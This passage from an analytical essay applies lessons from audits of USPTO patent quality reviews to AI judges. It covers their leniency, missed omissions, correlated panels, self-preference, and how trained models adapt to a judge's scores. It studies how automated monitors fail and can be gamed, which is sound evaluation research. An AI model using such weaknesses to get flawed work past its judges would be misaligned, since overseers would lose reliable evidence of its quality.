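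The formula effectively counts the 132 unreviewed decisions as correct, so examiners can improve their quality rating by issuing more decisions. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Patent Quality Assurance Practices* (2015) shows the same calculation under the rule at the time, which required supervisors to review only four decisions a year. An examiner with errors in all four would be rated "fully successful" after issuing 62 decisions, with an error rate of 6.45 percent. After 73 decisions, the error rate would fall to 5.47 percent and the rating would rise to "commendable."

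Dividing by the number of decisions reviewed would fix the formula, but with eight reviews, a single error would give a rate of 12.5 percent and fail the examiner. The office would need either more reviews per examiner or a different limit.

Some errors never enter the calculation. Supervisors do not have to choose decisions at random, and one examiner told GAO that they were allowed to pick the decisions for review and took particular care over those. Five errors in one decision count as one. Supervisors can also coach an examiner instead of charging an error, and officials said supervisors usually do so the first time or two.

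The office uses supervisors' records to measure quality, so it doesn't count errors that supervisors forgive. Coaching an examiner instead of charging an error is reasonable when the examiner is still learning. But in 2015 supervisors also had a self-interested reason to forgive errors, because examiners could contest a charge and the dispute took up the supervisor's time.

In fiscal 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, "commendable" or "outstanding." The department defines commendable work as "unusually good." The share was over 95 percent in fiscal 2011 to 2013, but the decline is hard to interpret because the office changed its rating rules in between. In the earlier period, the office gave written warnings to 264 examiners about output and seven about quality, which shows more clearly what it enforced.

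### Why 92 to 98 percent becomes 84 percent

The random reviews avoid the supervisors' selection problem, but the office presents their results in a flattering way. For fiscal 2023 it reported a separate compliance rate for each of the four legal requirements (eligibility, novelty, nonobviousness and clear disclosure), ranging from 92 to 98 percent. Only 84 percent of decisions complied with all four.

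Both sets of figures can be correct because different decisions fail on different requirements. Suppose that out of 100 decisions, 2 fail on eligibility, 3 on novelty, 8 on obviousness and 5 on disclosure. The compliance rates for the four requirements are then 98, 97, 92 and 95 percent. If two decisions fail on two requirements each and the rest fail on one, the 18 failures are spread over 16 decisions, and the overall compliance rate is 84 percent.

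The overall compliance rate can't be calculated from the separate rates alone, because it also depends on how many decisions failed more than one requirement. For fiscal 2025, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published compliance rates of 97.9 percent for eligibility, 96.2 for novelty, 94.6 for nonobviousness and 94.8 for disclosure. Overall compliance was 83.5 percent if no decision failed more than one requirement, and 94.6 percent if every failing decision failed on nonobviousness.

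The office calculates the overall rate and includes it in data that anyone can download, but when GAO reported, the office had set no goal for it. The 84 percent does not mean that 16 percent of patents are invalid. The sample includes rejections, many of which examiners later withdraw, and a reviewer can mark a decision noncompliant because the examiner was too strict.

The headline figures also omit double patenting, which means granting an owner a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent…* (2025) looked at continuing applications, which build on an inventor's earlier application and make up almost a quarter of the total. Reviewers had found errors in about 17 percent of decisions on these applications in fiscal 2021 to 2023. Including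 double patenting raised that to about 25 percent. The patent office replied that its downloadable data already cover such errors.

### Correcting mistakes in one direction

Reviewers make mistakes too, so rechecking their findings makes sense. From October 2020 to May 2024, the quality office changed the results of 41 completed random reviews for reasons other than technical slips. GAO found that 39 of the 41 changed from noncompliant to compliant. For 30 of them, the formal record did not explain why.

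Officials gave several reasons for the imbalance. The office's policy is not to raise new objections after reviewers have shared a finding with the examiner's division, so managers can withdraw an error but generally can't add one. Divisions also have good reason to dispute errors but little reason to report ones that reviewers missed, because errors lower their scores.

These 41 changes barely affected the published rates. The office completed roughly 44,000 random reviews in that time, so a net 37 changes in the examiners' favour amount to less than a tenth of a percentage point. The more serious problem is that most findings did not have to be rechecked. The Inspector General found that a noncompliant finding could go through up to eight further stages of checking, but a compliant finding, or pass, was rechecked only if a supervisor chose to do so. Passes made up about 82 percent of all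 findings, and the office had no evidence that supervisors had rechecked any of them in three years.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects an error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Reviewers catch 150 of these and wrongly flag 40 sound decisions. They pass the other 810, including 50 wrong ones. Suppose also that anyone who rechecks a finding always gets it right.

| Stage | Decisions counted as wrong | Reported error rate |
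|---|---|---|
| First review | 190 | 19% |
| After rechecking only the flagged decisions | 150 | 15% |
| After rechecking the passed decisions as well | 200 | 20% |

The first review's error rate came close to the true rate of 20 percent because the 40 false alarms nearly cancelled out the 50 missed errors. Rechecking only the flags removed the false alarms but left the missed errors, so the reported rate moved further from the true rate.

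Rechecking flags protects examiners from unfair criticism, and in this example it raises the share of correct flags from 79 to 100 percent. But to estimate the error rate, the office must also recheck some passes. If it rechecked a random tenth of them, or 81 decisions, it would find about five errors, which suggests about 50 missed errors among all the passes.

The office defended its procedure by saying that a pass reflects agreement between two people, the reviewer and a senior examiner, whereas a flag means that they disagree. Their agreement is good evidence if they are likely to make different mistakes, but they may well miss the same documents. *USPTO Has Opportunities to Improve its Patent Examination Process* (2021), a Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General report written by the MITRE Corporation, found that reviewers had four hours per decision. If an examiner overlooks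 a document in a search of about eight hours, a reviewer with half that time for the entire review may well overlook it too. Missing documents were also the reason for most of the invalidations described earlier, so agreement is least reassuring about the most common known cause of false passes.

### The audit that could not find lenient reviewers

The quality office also had a procedure for auditing reviewers whose findings were out of line. For each requirement, it calculated the average share of decisions that reviewers flagged, and investigated anyone more than three standard deviations above or below that average. But reviewers flagged few decisions and their rates varied a lot, so the lower limit was below zero and the procedure could not identify reviewers who were too lenient.

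One reviewer flagged 3 of 231 decisions for mistakes about obviousness, while the average was about 11 percent. At the average rate, the reviewer would have flagged about 25, and chance would usually change that by only about five either way, so three is far outside the usual range. A test that accounted for how many decisions each reviewer had checked would have singled out anyone who flagged fewer than about 5 percent of 231 decisions.

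That reviewer was not necessarily lenient, because the office assigns reviewers by technology and this one may have received unusually good work. But the result warranted an investigation, which the office did not carry out. It also failed to audit any of the eight reviewers, out of 62, whose flag rates were significantly low in at least two of the three years.

The Inspector General warned that reviewers might become more lenient, deliberately or not, when passing a decision brings them less scrutiny. This is plausible, but the audit didn't test whether it had happened.

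In its response, the office called the three-standard-deviation rule a well-respected method but acknowledged that the rule was better at catching strict reviewers than lenient ones. The office had begun testing a new procedure for checking passes.

### Errors that reviewers found and nobody fixed

The Inspector General also checked whether supervisors had corrected the errors that reviewers caught. The auditors sampled 65 of 2,938 decisions on continuing applications in which reviewers had found an error. Supervisors had not corrected the error in 23 of the 65, or 35 percent, plus or minus about 10 percentage points.

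In ten of the 23 cases, the office issued a patent after its own reviewer had found that the examiner should have made a further rejection. The computer system automatically held back allowances that broke one of the four main requirements, but any manager in the division could release the hold without fixing the problem. Disagreement with the reviewers explains little of this, because the division had agreed that there was an error in eight of the eleven decisions, out of the 23, that broke a main requirement.

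Divisions said some errors no longer needed correcting because the applicant had amended or dropped the claim. But if the examiner had wrongly rejected that claim, the applicant may have given up protection for no good reason.

In 51 of the 65 cases, the auditors also found no evidence that supervisors had coached the examiner about the error. The office replied that supervisors coach regularly without always recording it, and that they had logged more than 68,000 reviews in fiscal 2023. Some of these examiners may have been coached, but the 68,000 reviews don't show whether they were, because the total includes praise for good work and reviews of unrelated decisions.

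### The same problems for ten years

The audits of 2015, 2021 and 2025 looked at different parts of the system, but several findings recur.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' reviews | Errors in all four required reviews could earn a "commendable" rating | Supervisors' reviews did not track the quality office's results | Errors in all eight required reviews could still earn a pass |
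| Random reviews | Some reviewers did not record certain errors for 6 to 12 months after new guidance | Reviewers had four hours per decision | Managers' corrections almost always favoured examiners |
| Checks on reviewers | Internal audits tested only written procedures | The office did not measure whether its reviews worked | Audits could not select lenient reviewers |

The unrecorded errors of 2015 came from an informal grace period that reviewers gave examiners after a court decision changed the rules. Some reviewers allowed six months and others twelve. During that time, they marked errors "Needs Attention," a label that didn't count in the official rate. Reviewers put the label on about 21 percent of decisions, but they also used it for trivial matters such as an unticked box, so nobody knows how many errors were left out of the rate. The internal auditors missed this unwritten practice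 because they checked whether staff followed the written procedures.

In 2021, MITRE mainly criticized the patent office for never testing its quality reviews against anything outside them. The office based its compliance targets on its own past performance. In surveys, patent lawyers and applicants were unhappy with decisions on eligibility, where reviewers found few errors, and satisfied with those on novelty and obviousness, where reviewers found more. The surveys may be wrong, since applicants have little reason to complain about a lenient decision, but the office had not investigated the mismatch.

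MITRE also recommended giving some randomly chosen applications to two examiners in parallel, to measure how often they agree. The office accepted that recommendation but objected to the suggestion that its quality figures were inaccurate. MITRE answered that it had not estimated the reviewers' error rate, but was concerned that the office had not tried to measure how well the reviews worked.

### Reforms since the audits

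The office accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and all six that the Inspector General made in 2025. It agreed to recheck compliant findings as regularly as noncompliant ones, record why it changes a result, and set a goal for overall compliance. In January 2026 GAO still listed its eight recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed the changes, though the office may have begun some of them. As of May 2026, the office's public description of its random reviews still mentioned a supervisor's check only for noncompliant findings and gave a lower target of about 10,000 reviews a year.

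Starting in fiscal 2026, USPTO is adding reviews in areas where its statistics show unusually large deviations. This should help find examiners who depart from the norm, but it won't reveal a mistake that all examiners make. Some deviations will also come from differences in the applications.

Since October 2025, the office has required examiners to meet 100 percent of their production goal, up from 95 percent, according to Datta and Shinbashi (2026). Officials also described closer scrutiny by supervisors, Schliep (2025) reported in *Patent Examiners Facing Productivity Push, Higher Standards*. Robertson (2025) found in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* that some examiners expect quality to fall.

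The USPTO points out that it exceeded all four of its compliance targets in 2025 while reducing its backlog. In fiscal 2020 it had missed three of them. It has since lowered three targets, but the 2025 results would have met the old ones too. Examiners may have improved, but the figures come from the same random reviews that the auditors criticised, so reviewers may instead have become more lenient.

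### Rules for checking an AI judge

The same arithmetic applies to any judge whose work someone checks, including AI judges, which the audits did not cover. A developer should calculate the error rate from only the re-reviewed outputs. If an AI judge scores 100,000 outputs and a random re-review of 500 finds 50 wrong verdicts, the estimated error rate is 10 percent. The patent office's formula would divide the 50 errors by all 100,000 outputs and give 0.05 percent, and that figure would fall further if the judge scored more outputs.

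Re-reviewers should check both passes and rejections and be able to overturn either. Relying on complaints alone will produce the same imbalance as at the patent office, because the people or systems under review will mostly contest rejections. A developer who re-reviews passes and rejections at different rates must weight the results accordingly. The team whose bonus or release date depends on the error rate should not have the final say over corrections, and every correction should include a written reason.

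Many AI judges score outputs against a list of criteria, so developers should report how often a judge gets every criterion right on the same output. If a judge is right 98 percent of the time on each of ten criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right 82 percent of the time.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to excuse a judge's error, for example just after they change its instructions. They should still record the error and decide separately how to respond. They should also track whether anyone repaired the faulty output and whether the judge repeats the mistake after an update. If the AI judge supplies training rewards, developers may also have to repair the model that learned from the wrong scores.

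## Experiments with AI judges

Researchers have tested whether AI judges have the weaknesses found in patent examiners. They can give the judges the same items repeatedly and plant the errors themselves. AI judges clearly share some weaknesses, including wide differences in leniency and a tendency to overlook the same things. There is much less evidence that they pass more items when they have less time.

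### Simulated patent examiners

Jang and colleagues came closest to reproducing patent examination with AI judges. They had 14 simulated examiners, two copies each of seven profiles, decide 100 appealed cases. The share of favourable decisions (grants or calls for amendment) ranged from 7.0 percent for the "veteran strict" profile to 99.5 percent for the "lenient advocate." Four moderate profiles fell between 40 and 48 percent.

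Strictness had by far the largest effect on the favourable rate, while changing any other single trait moved that rate by less than 7 points. The instructions determined the direction of the strictness effect, but its size is an experimental result.

The team also counts the effect of seniority as a finding, but the evidence for it is weak. The senior profile's favourable rate was 6.4 points above the neutral rate, although its instructions did not specify which way seniority should push a decision. Human examiners also grant more after promotion. However, the senior profile included a note about time pressure, and a 6-point difference over 200 decisions could be chance. Another profile's favourable rate was 3.9 points above neutral even though its instructions made it easier to reject claims as obvious.

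The lenient advocate's 99.5 percent is far above the roughly 55 percent predicted by adding up the separate effects of its traits. Jang and colleagues conclude that lenient traits reinforce one another, but two instructions that the prediction leaves out could explain much of the gap. Only this profile was lenient enough to be told to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, and only this profile had to find an explicit suggestion in the prior art before combining documents.

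In a smaller trial, the team gave 14 examiners almost identical neutral settings and had each decide the same ten cases. Their favourable rates ranged from 0 to 40 percent. Chance alone would produce a spread of about that size, given how the examiners split on each case, so the trial is no evidence that any of them was stricter than the rest.

Jang and colleagues then reran 50 of the cases with an added warning about oversight. According to the warning, auditors would record missed grounds for rejection as permanent defects, and a wrongful grant would count against the examiner personally, while an appeal could correct a wrongful rejection.

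| Profile | Favourable rate without the warning | With the warning | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient advocate | 100% | 97% | −3 |
| Senior examiner | 54% | 36% | −18 |
| Broad interpreter | 53% | 32% | −21 |
| Easy combiner | 53% | 40% | −13 |
| Domain specialist | 48% | 28% | −20 |
| Strict gatekeeper | 13% | 6% | −7 |
| Veteran strict | 9% | 4% | −5 |

The direction of the effect again follows from the wording, which made wrongful grants riskier for the examiner than wrongful rejections. The new finding is that the effect was uneven. The warning hardly changed the decisions of the profile that accepted almost everything, while the two strictest profiles, which had made few favourable decisions, made about half as many. The team reports favourable rates but not whether the additional rejections were correct, so the warning may have reduced leniency without improving skill.

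The simulated examiners also all tended to overlook eligibility. It was an issue in 29 of the 100 cases, and they raised it in only one of them. The eight-stage procedure had no stage for eligibility, only a general instruction to flag claims that might cover an abstract idea. In one case the PTAB upheld the rejection of a business method as ineligible, but all 14 examiners, including the four strict ones, reached a favourable decision. Their agreement was no evidence that the method was eligible, because none of them had applied the eligibility test.

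The simulation also leaves out the most common known cause of examiners' false passes, which is failing to find prior art. Jang and colleagues gave their examiners the prior art from the appeal records, so the examiners did not have to search for it.

Two other models then graded the written reasoning behind all 1,400 decisions against a five-item checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.9 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70.1 percent. They gave the same verdict on 71.7 percent of the decisions, but two graders with those pass rates would agree on 69 percent by chance. In 392 of the 396 disagreements, Sonnet passed the reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it.

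GPT-5.6 Sol's most common objection was that an examiner had combined several documents to find a lack of novelty. That would be a legal error, because the novelty test allows only a single source. Patent professionals have not yet checked which grader was right.

### Judges that reason less

Examiners granted more patents when they had less time. A rough equivalent for an AI judge is cutting the reasoning it writes before its verdict, and experiments that did this have found no consistent effect.

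*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared AI judges with human experts on 200 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0 percent of pass-or-fail decisions, both at its default setting and at a high reasoning setting that cost four times as much. More reasoning made a large difference for another model, GPT-OSS-120B. Every judge had a correct solution to compare with, which probably reduced the need for reasoning.

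*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) switched reasoning on and off in a judge that scored plans for using software tools. In 24 comparisons, the judge's agreement with an automatic answer key never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) used much smaller models and turned reasoning off after finding that it led to malformed answers without improving accuracy.

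*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests whether a judge shifts toward false passes or false rejections, which overall agreement does not show. The model Qwen3-32B checked an AI agent's actions before the agent carried them out. On the longest retail tasks, it wrongly rejected more than 93 percent of acceptable items whether or not it reasoned first. As items grew longer, its ability to tell good items from bad ones fell faster with reasoning than without. In a second set of tasks, reasoning made no difference.

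None of this suggests that a hurried AI judge becomes lenient in the way a hurried examiner does. But the comparison is loose, because a judge that writes no reasoning can still read everything it is given, whereas an examiner with fewer hours searches less. A closer test would limit how many searches a judge may run. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that use only the material supplied from those that look for more evidence, for example by retrieving documents or running code. It reports uneven gains from the second kind, but the tests mostly measured preferences between answers, and a judge may have little need to look anything up in such tests.

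There is better evidence that the default verdict matters. Verma and colleagues told judges that had no reference answer to give full marks by default. They then changed the default to half marks and reran the hardest tasks. Agreement with the answer key rose by 5.6 points for plans from the weakest model and by only 0.4 points for plans from a much stronger one. We would expect this if judges fall back on the default when they cannot find a fault, because a generous default causes the most errors when many outputs are bad.

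### Faults of omission

Most known false passes at the patent office involve a document the examiner never found. AI judges also have trouble noticing what is missing, even when they could tell from the material they are given.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on notes that summarise medical consultations. Each judge received the transcript and the note. The team built 500 pairs, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower. Guessing would give a rate of 50 percent. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79 to 94 percent when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing.

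Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt mostly changed how often judges raised an alarm, without making the alarms reliable. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, but they still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of them and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of clean notes. Another caught 36.9 percent and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent.

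Difficulty catching omissions may be particular to AI judges. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Judges of mathematics show a similar pattern. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 cases in which a proof checker disagreed with a stronger model. The checker was wrong in 13 of them, and in 10 of those it accepted a solution that left out an important step. This count excludes any omission that both models missed.

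An AI patent examiner would face a harder problem, because the missing fact in the medical test was in the transcript, while an overlooked patent or thesis is outside the file. A judge that cannot spot a gap between two texts it has read is unlikely to notice that its search was incomplete.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Studies of AI judges have found both extreme leniency and extreme strictness. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most judges recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, a pattern the team calls agreeableness bias.

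High overall accuracy hid the problem, because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. A judge that recognised 96 percent of the valid feedback and caught 25 percent of the invalid feedback would be right 90.7 percent of the time, which is less than the 92.5 percent it would score by calling everything valid.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, with AI judges rejecting many correct recommendations. Five judges reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the evidence for each faulty one included a customer review that revealed the fault. Over 4,551 judgments, the judges caught more than 99 percent of the faulty recommendations.

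Judges rejected correct recommendations more often when the assistant described how carefully it had checked its answer. In the trials where reviews did not name the restaurant, judges rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations that came without an explanation and 60 percent of those with a detailed one. For qwen3-next-80b, the rate rose from 58 percent with no explanation to 96 percent with the most elaborate one. The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose much less, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

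The missing names caused part of the problem. In about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections in these trials, the judge's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason and, with the most elaborate explanation, cut qwen3-next-80b's wrongful rejection rate from 96 to 65 percent. In about half of the wrongful rejections that remained, the judge treated claims as wrong if the reviews did not confirm them. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims before deciding.

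To separate leniency from skill, Chen and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of faulty items rejected) − z(share of sound items rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Greater skill raises d′, while a change in leniency alone leaves it the same. The measure assumes that how acceptable items look follows a bell curve, both for sound items and for faulty ones. The slope test for examiners did not require this assumption.

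The table shows this measure for three experiments. The figures for Chen and colleagues come from their results for reviews without names, and the other d′ values are calculated from each study's error rates.

| Task and judge | Sound items rejected | Faulty items passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student feedback: a judge that recognises 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones | 4% | 75% | 1.1 |
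| Student feedback: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 47% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad proofs: Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 28% | 2.3 |
| Olympiad proofs: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Restaurants: five judges, no explanation | 39% | 1% | 2.4 |
| Restaurants: five judges, detailed explanation | 60% | 0% | 2.7 |

Within each task, the judges differ mainly in leniency. In the study by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, but it also rejected valid feedback more often than any other judge. By this measure, it was stricter than a typical judge but no more skilled.

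Accuracy is a poor way to rank judges of proofs because the ranking can change with the share of proofs that are faulty. On all 1,000 proofs in Grayzel's benchmark, DeepSeek agreed with the human experts 87.3 percent of the time and Gemma 80.1 percent. About 66 percent of the proofs were faulty, which favoured DeepSeek, the stricter judge. If 66 percent had been sound and each judge had kept the same error rates on sound and faulty proofs, Gemma would have been right 87.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek 84.4 percent.

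Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed explanations made judges stricter without making them less skilled. The evidence that judges became stricter is good, but this experiment could hardly have detected a change in skill. The judges caught nearly every fault in every condition, so d′, the measure of skill, depends on a handful of misses.

The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. A judge could find the fault in a restaurant recommendation by reading one review, while a judge of programming feedback had to work out what a student's code did and what the student meant it to do. The models and instructions also differed. Neither result shows that AI judges are lenient or strict in general.

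Leniency can also vary widely between judges on a single task. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three leading models judged the same answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5 percent of the items, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7 percent. Differences in the items cannot explain this gap, whereas they might explain part of the gap between two patent examiners.

Judges can make both kinds of error on very hard material. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test with 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. The standard judges missed the planted flaws and also objected to valid proofs, often over notation that mathematicians take for granted. A judge that checked the proofs step by step caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the valid ones. This is a large improvement, but the test included only 21 proofs.

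### Repeated runs and new versions

Some AI judges give different verdicts on the same item when the judgment is repeated. Chen and colleagues ran every judgment three times. Both versions of Claude Opus changed their verdict in about 1 percent of cases, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 16.8 percent. When Grayzel repeated a test of GPT-OSS-120B on 200 proofs, the model's agreement with the experts ranged from about 83 to 88 percent. Some of that variation may come from differences between the outside companies that ran the model, since more than one could handle the requests.

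Irrelevant changes also affect verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked judges which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers. MiniMax M2.7 changed its choice 14.7 percent of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B 32.0 percent of the time. Dussert found that reordering the questions on a checklist could reduce a small model's agreement with the correct answers by up to 25 points.

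We know less about what happens when a developer installs a new version of a judge. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of MiniMax on three sets of paired answers and one set of graded answers. On the paired answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was clearly larger than chance would produce.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still disagree about many items if each is right where the other is wrong. Most of these tests also asked the judge to choose between two answers, which gives no pass rate, so they cannot show whether leniency changed between versions.

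In the restaurant study, the two versions of Claude Opus wrongly rejected 22 and 26 percent of correct recommendations when there was no explanation. Each figure is based on about 57 judgments, so the difference is two or three judgments.

Replacing the model can have a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues reran part of their experiment on five other models with identical instructions. The lenient advocate was always the most lenient profile, but its favourable rate was 62 percent on Qwen3-8B and 82 percent on Qwen3-32B, compared with 99.5 percent on the original, much larger model from the same family. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that the choice of model was the largest source of disagreement between judges. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge should therefore expect its pass rate to change, even if the instructions stay the same.

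### Many judges with few independent opinions

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. That works only if the judges make different errors. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

nₑ = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are equivalent to ten independent judges when ρ is 0 and to a single judge when ρ is 1.

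*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten judges was worth only 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about five. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

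Asking one model several times helps even less, because repetition removes random variation but not the mistakes that the model makes every time. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen model. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with five.

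Stronger models have the same problem. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two very hard problems. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor supplying a correct solution fixed this.

High agreement can even be a sign that judges lack information they need. Verma and colleagues had six judges score tool-use plans for 3,808 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with and without a reference answer. On average, pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1 percent of the time with the reference and 92.6 percent without it. But without the reference, their scores on the hardest tasks were less accurate for most of the models that wrote the plans.

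Much of this agreement arises because judges give full marks by default, so two judges that both fail to find a fault will agree. The patent office made a similar mistake when it treated agreement between a reviewer and a senior examiner as a reason not to recheck a pass.

The six judges ranged from small open models to the most capable commercial ones. On the hardest tasks without a reference, each judge agreed with the answer key 77 to 82 percent of the time for most of the models that wrote the plans. Averaging all six gave 79.5 percent, slightly below the best single judge.

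Some errors that judges share may be mistakes in the answer key, so someone should also check the key when every judge disagrees with it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of judge, even when the language models reasoned at high effort. The paper lists several possible causes, including common training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers, but the data could not separate these causes.

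A panel can still be useful for adjusting leniency. Grayzel combined three inexpensive judges of proofs under two voting rules. When a proof needed a majority to pass, the panel passed 16 percent of the faulty proofs and rejected 9 percent of the sound ones. When a proof needed all three votes, the panel passed 7 percent of the faulty proofs and rejected 22 percent of the sound ones. The panel's skill, measured by d′, was about the same under both rules. Even under the stricter rule, about one in seven proofs that passed was faulty.

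Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges caught only 19.2 percent of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised that to only 30.9 percent.

### Models that judge their own work

Patent examiners do not examine their own applications, but developers often use the same model to write and to judge. A model might favour its own work or that of closely related models. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) with job applications for 24 occupations, in which models systematically preferred applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. The measured bias was 67 to 82 percent, depending on the model.

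The evidence from Verma and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 both write and judge plans, is more mixed. On three of the four criteria, GPT-5.4 judged its own plans much as it judged others. On the fourth, the order of the steps, its bias in favour of its own plans was 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for plans by other models. The team noticed this only afterwards and cannot rule out another explanation.

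A model may accept a flawed proof it wrote because it favours its own style, or because it still holds the false belief that caused the error. To tell these apart, a developer could ask another model to reword the proof while keeping the error. A judge that favours its own style should then be less likely to accept the proof, while one with the false belief should still accept it.

### Tasks with known answers

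Nearly all these experiments use tasks that people can check, because researchers need correct answers to count a judge's errors. Grayzel and Jain et al. relied on experts' marks. Fox et al. and Chen et al. planted errors in otherwise sound work, and Verma et al. used a program to compare each plan with a known solution.

Even then, the answers treated as correct can be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 medical notes that other researchers use as models of good work, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. Scoring a judge against those notes would penalize it for correct answers where the notes are wrong.

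Having a correct solution to consult can also make judges look more capable than they would be without one, and nobody has one to give a judge of superhuman outputs. Grayzel's inexpensive judges did about as well as leading models when all had a correct solution. In a similar test without one, which Grayzel attributes to Naik and colleagues (2026), inexpensive judges were about 10 percent less accurate than leading models.

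In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges became less accurate as tasks got harder, and their accuracy fell about one and a half times as fast when they had no reference. This result may not extend to superhuman outputs, because Verma and colleagues made tasks harder by wording the user's request more vaguely, while the correct plan stayed the same. A judge that struggles with a vague request might do well on a clear but very advanced proof, or the reverse.

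We also can't tell from these experiments which error would be more common when a judge meets work it doesn't understand. The judge might find no fault and pass the work, as most judges of student feedback did, or reject whatever it can't confirm, as some judges of restaurant recommendations did. You et al. warn that a judge without access to outside evidence may penalise a valid approach because it is new. The default in the judge's instructions would probably matter a great deal, but none of these studies tested its effect on superhuman outputs.

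Planted errors are also limited to mistakes that people can think of. A judge could catch every planted error and still miss a kind of mistake that no person would recognise.

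## How applicants and trained models adapt to the judge

The experiments in the previous section gave AI judges fixed sets of items. In practice, whoever produces the items can adapt to the judge. Patent applicants learn what examiners have time to check, and training adjusts a model in response to the judge's scores. A judge that does well on a fixed test may therefore do badly when the producer adapts to it.

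### Using up the examiner's time

An applicant can rewrite the claims after the first office action, when the examiner has only about four hours left. Examiners in some of GAO's focus groups said that applicants sometimes file long or complicated amendments to exploit this. In the patent office's 2023 survey, examiners described applicants who start with claims so broad that they obscure the invention, then amend them heavily after the first action, which the examiners believed was an attempt to force a grant. By then, the examiner has spent most of the search time on the original claims.

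Officials acknowledged the practice but gave an innocent explanation. A company may not know when it files whether the invention will sell, so it spends little on the first set of claims and pays for more careful drafting once the invention looks profitable. This is plausible, and the only evidence for a deliberate tactic is the examiners' opinion. But claims submitted late get a shorter examination whatever the motive, so giving examiners more time for heavily rewritten claims would help in both cases.

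Applicants must also disclose earlier patents that are relevant to their invention. Examiners complained that some applicants submit very long lists, knowing that nobody will have time to read every patent on them. Officials again gave a different explanation, saying that applicants fear being accused of hiding something from the office.

The office tested how much these lists matter with a research unit of 36 experienced examiners. In the first round, examiners reported that when a list had more than 100 references, about 29 percent of reviews took less than an hour and 41 percent took three to four hours. In the second round, one group read the lists only after deciding whether applications were patentable. In the preliminary results, about 93 percent of these examiners did not change their first office action.

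The lists may add little to what examiners find on their own, in which case an examiner who spends four hours on one wastes the equivalent of almost half the usual search time. But examiners may also be reluctant to revise a decision they have already made, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also doesn't show that examiners can safely ignore the lists, since a single document among hundreds can defeat a claim.

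Long outputs may strain AI judges too, as Qwen3-32B's results on the longest retail tasks suggested.

### Steering and wording

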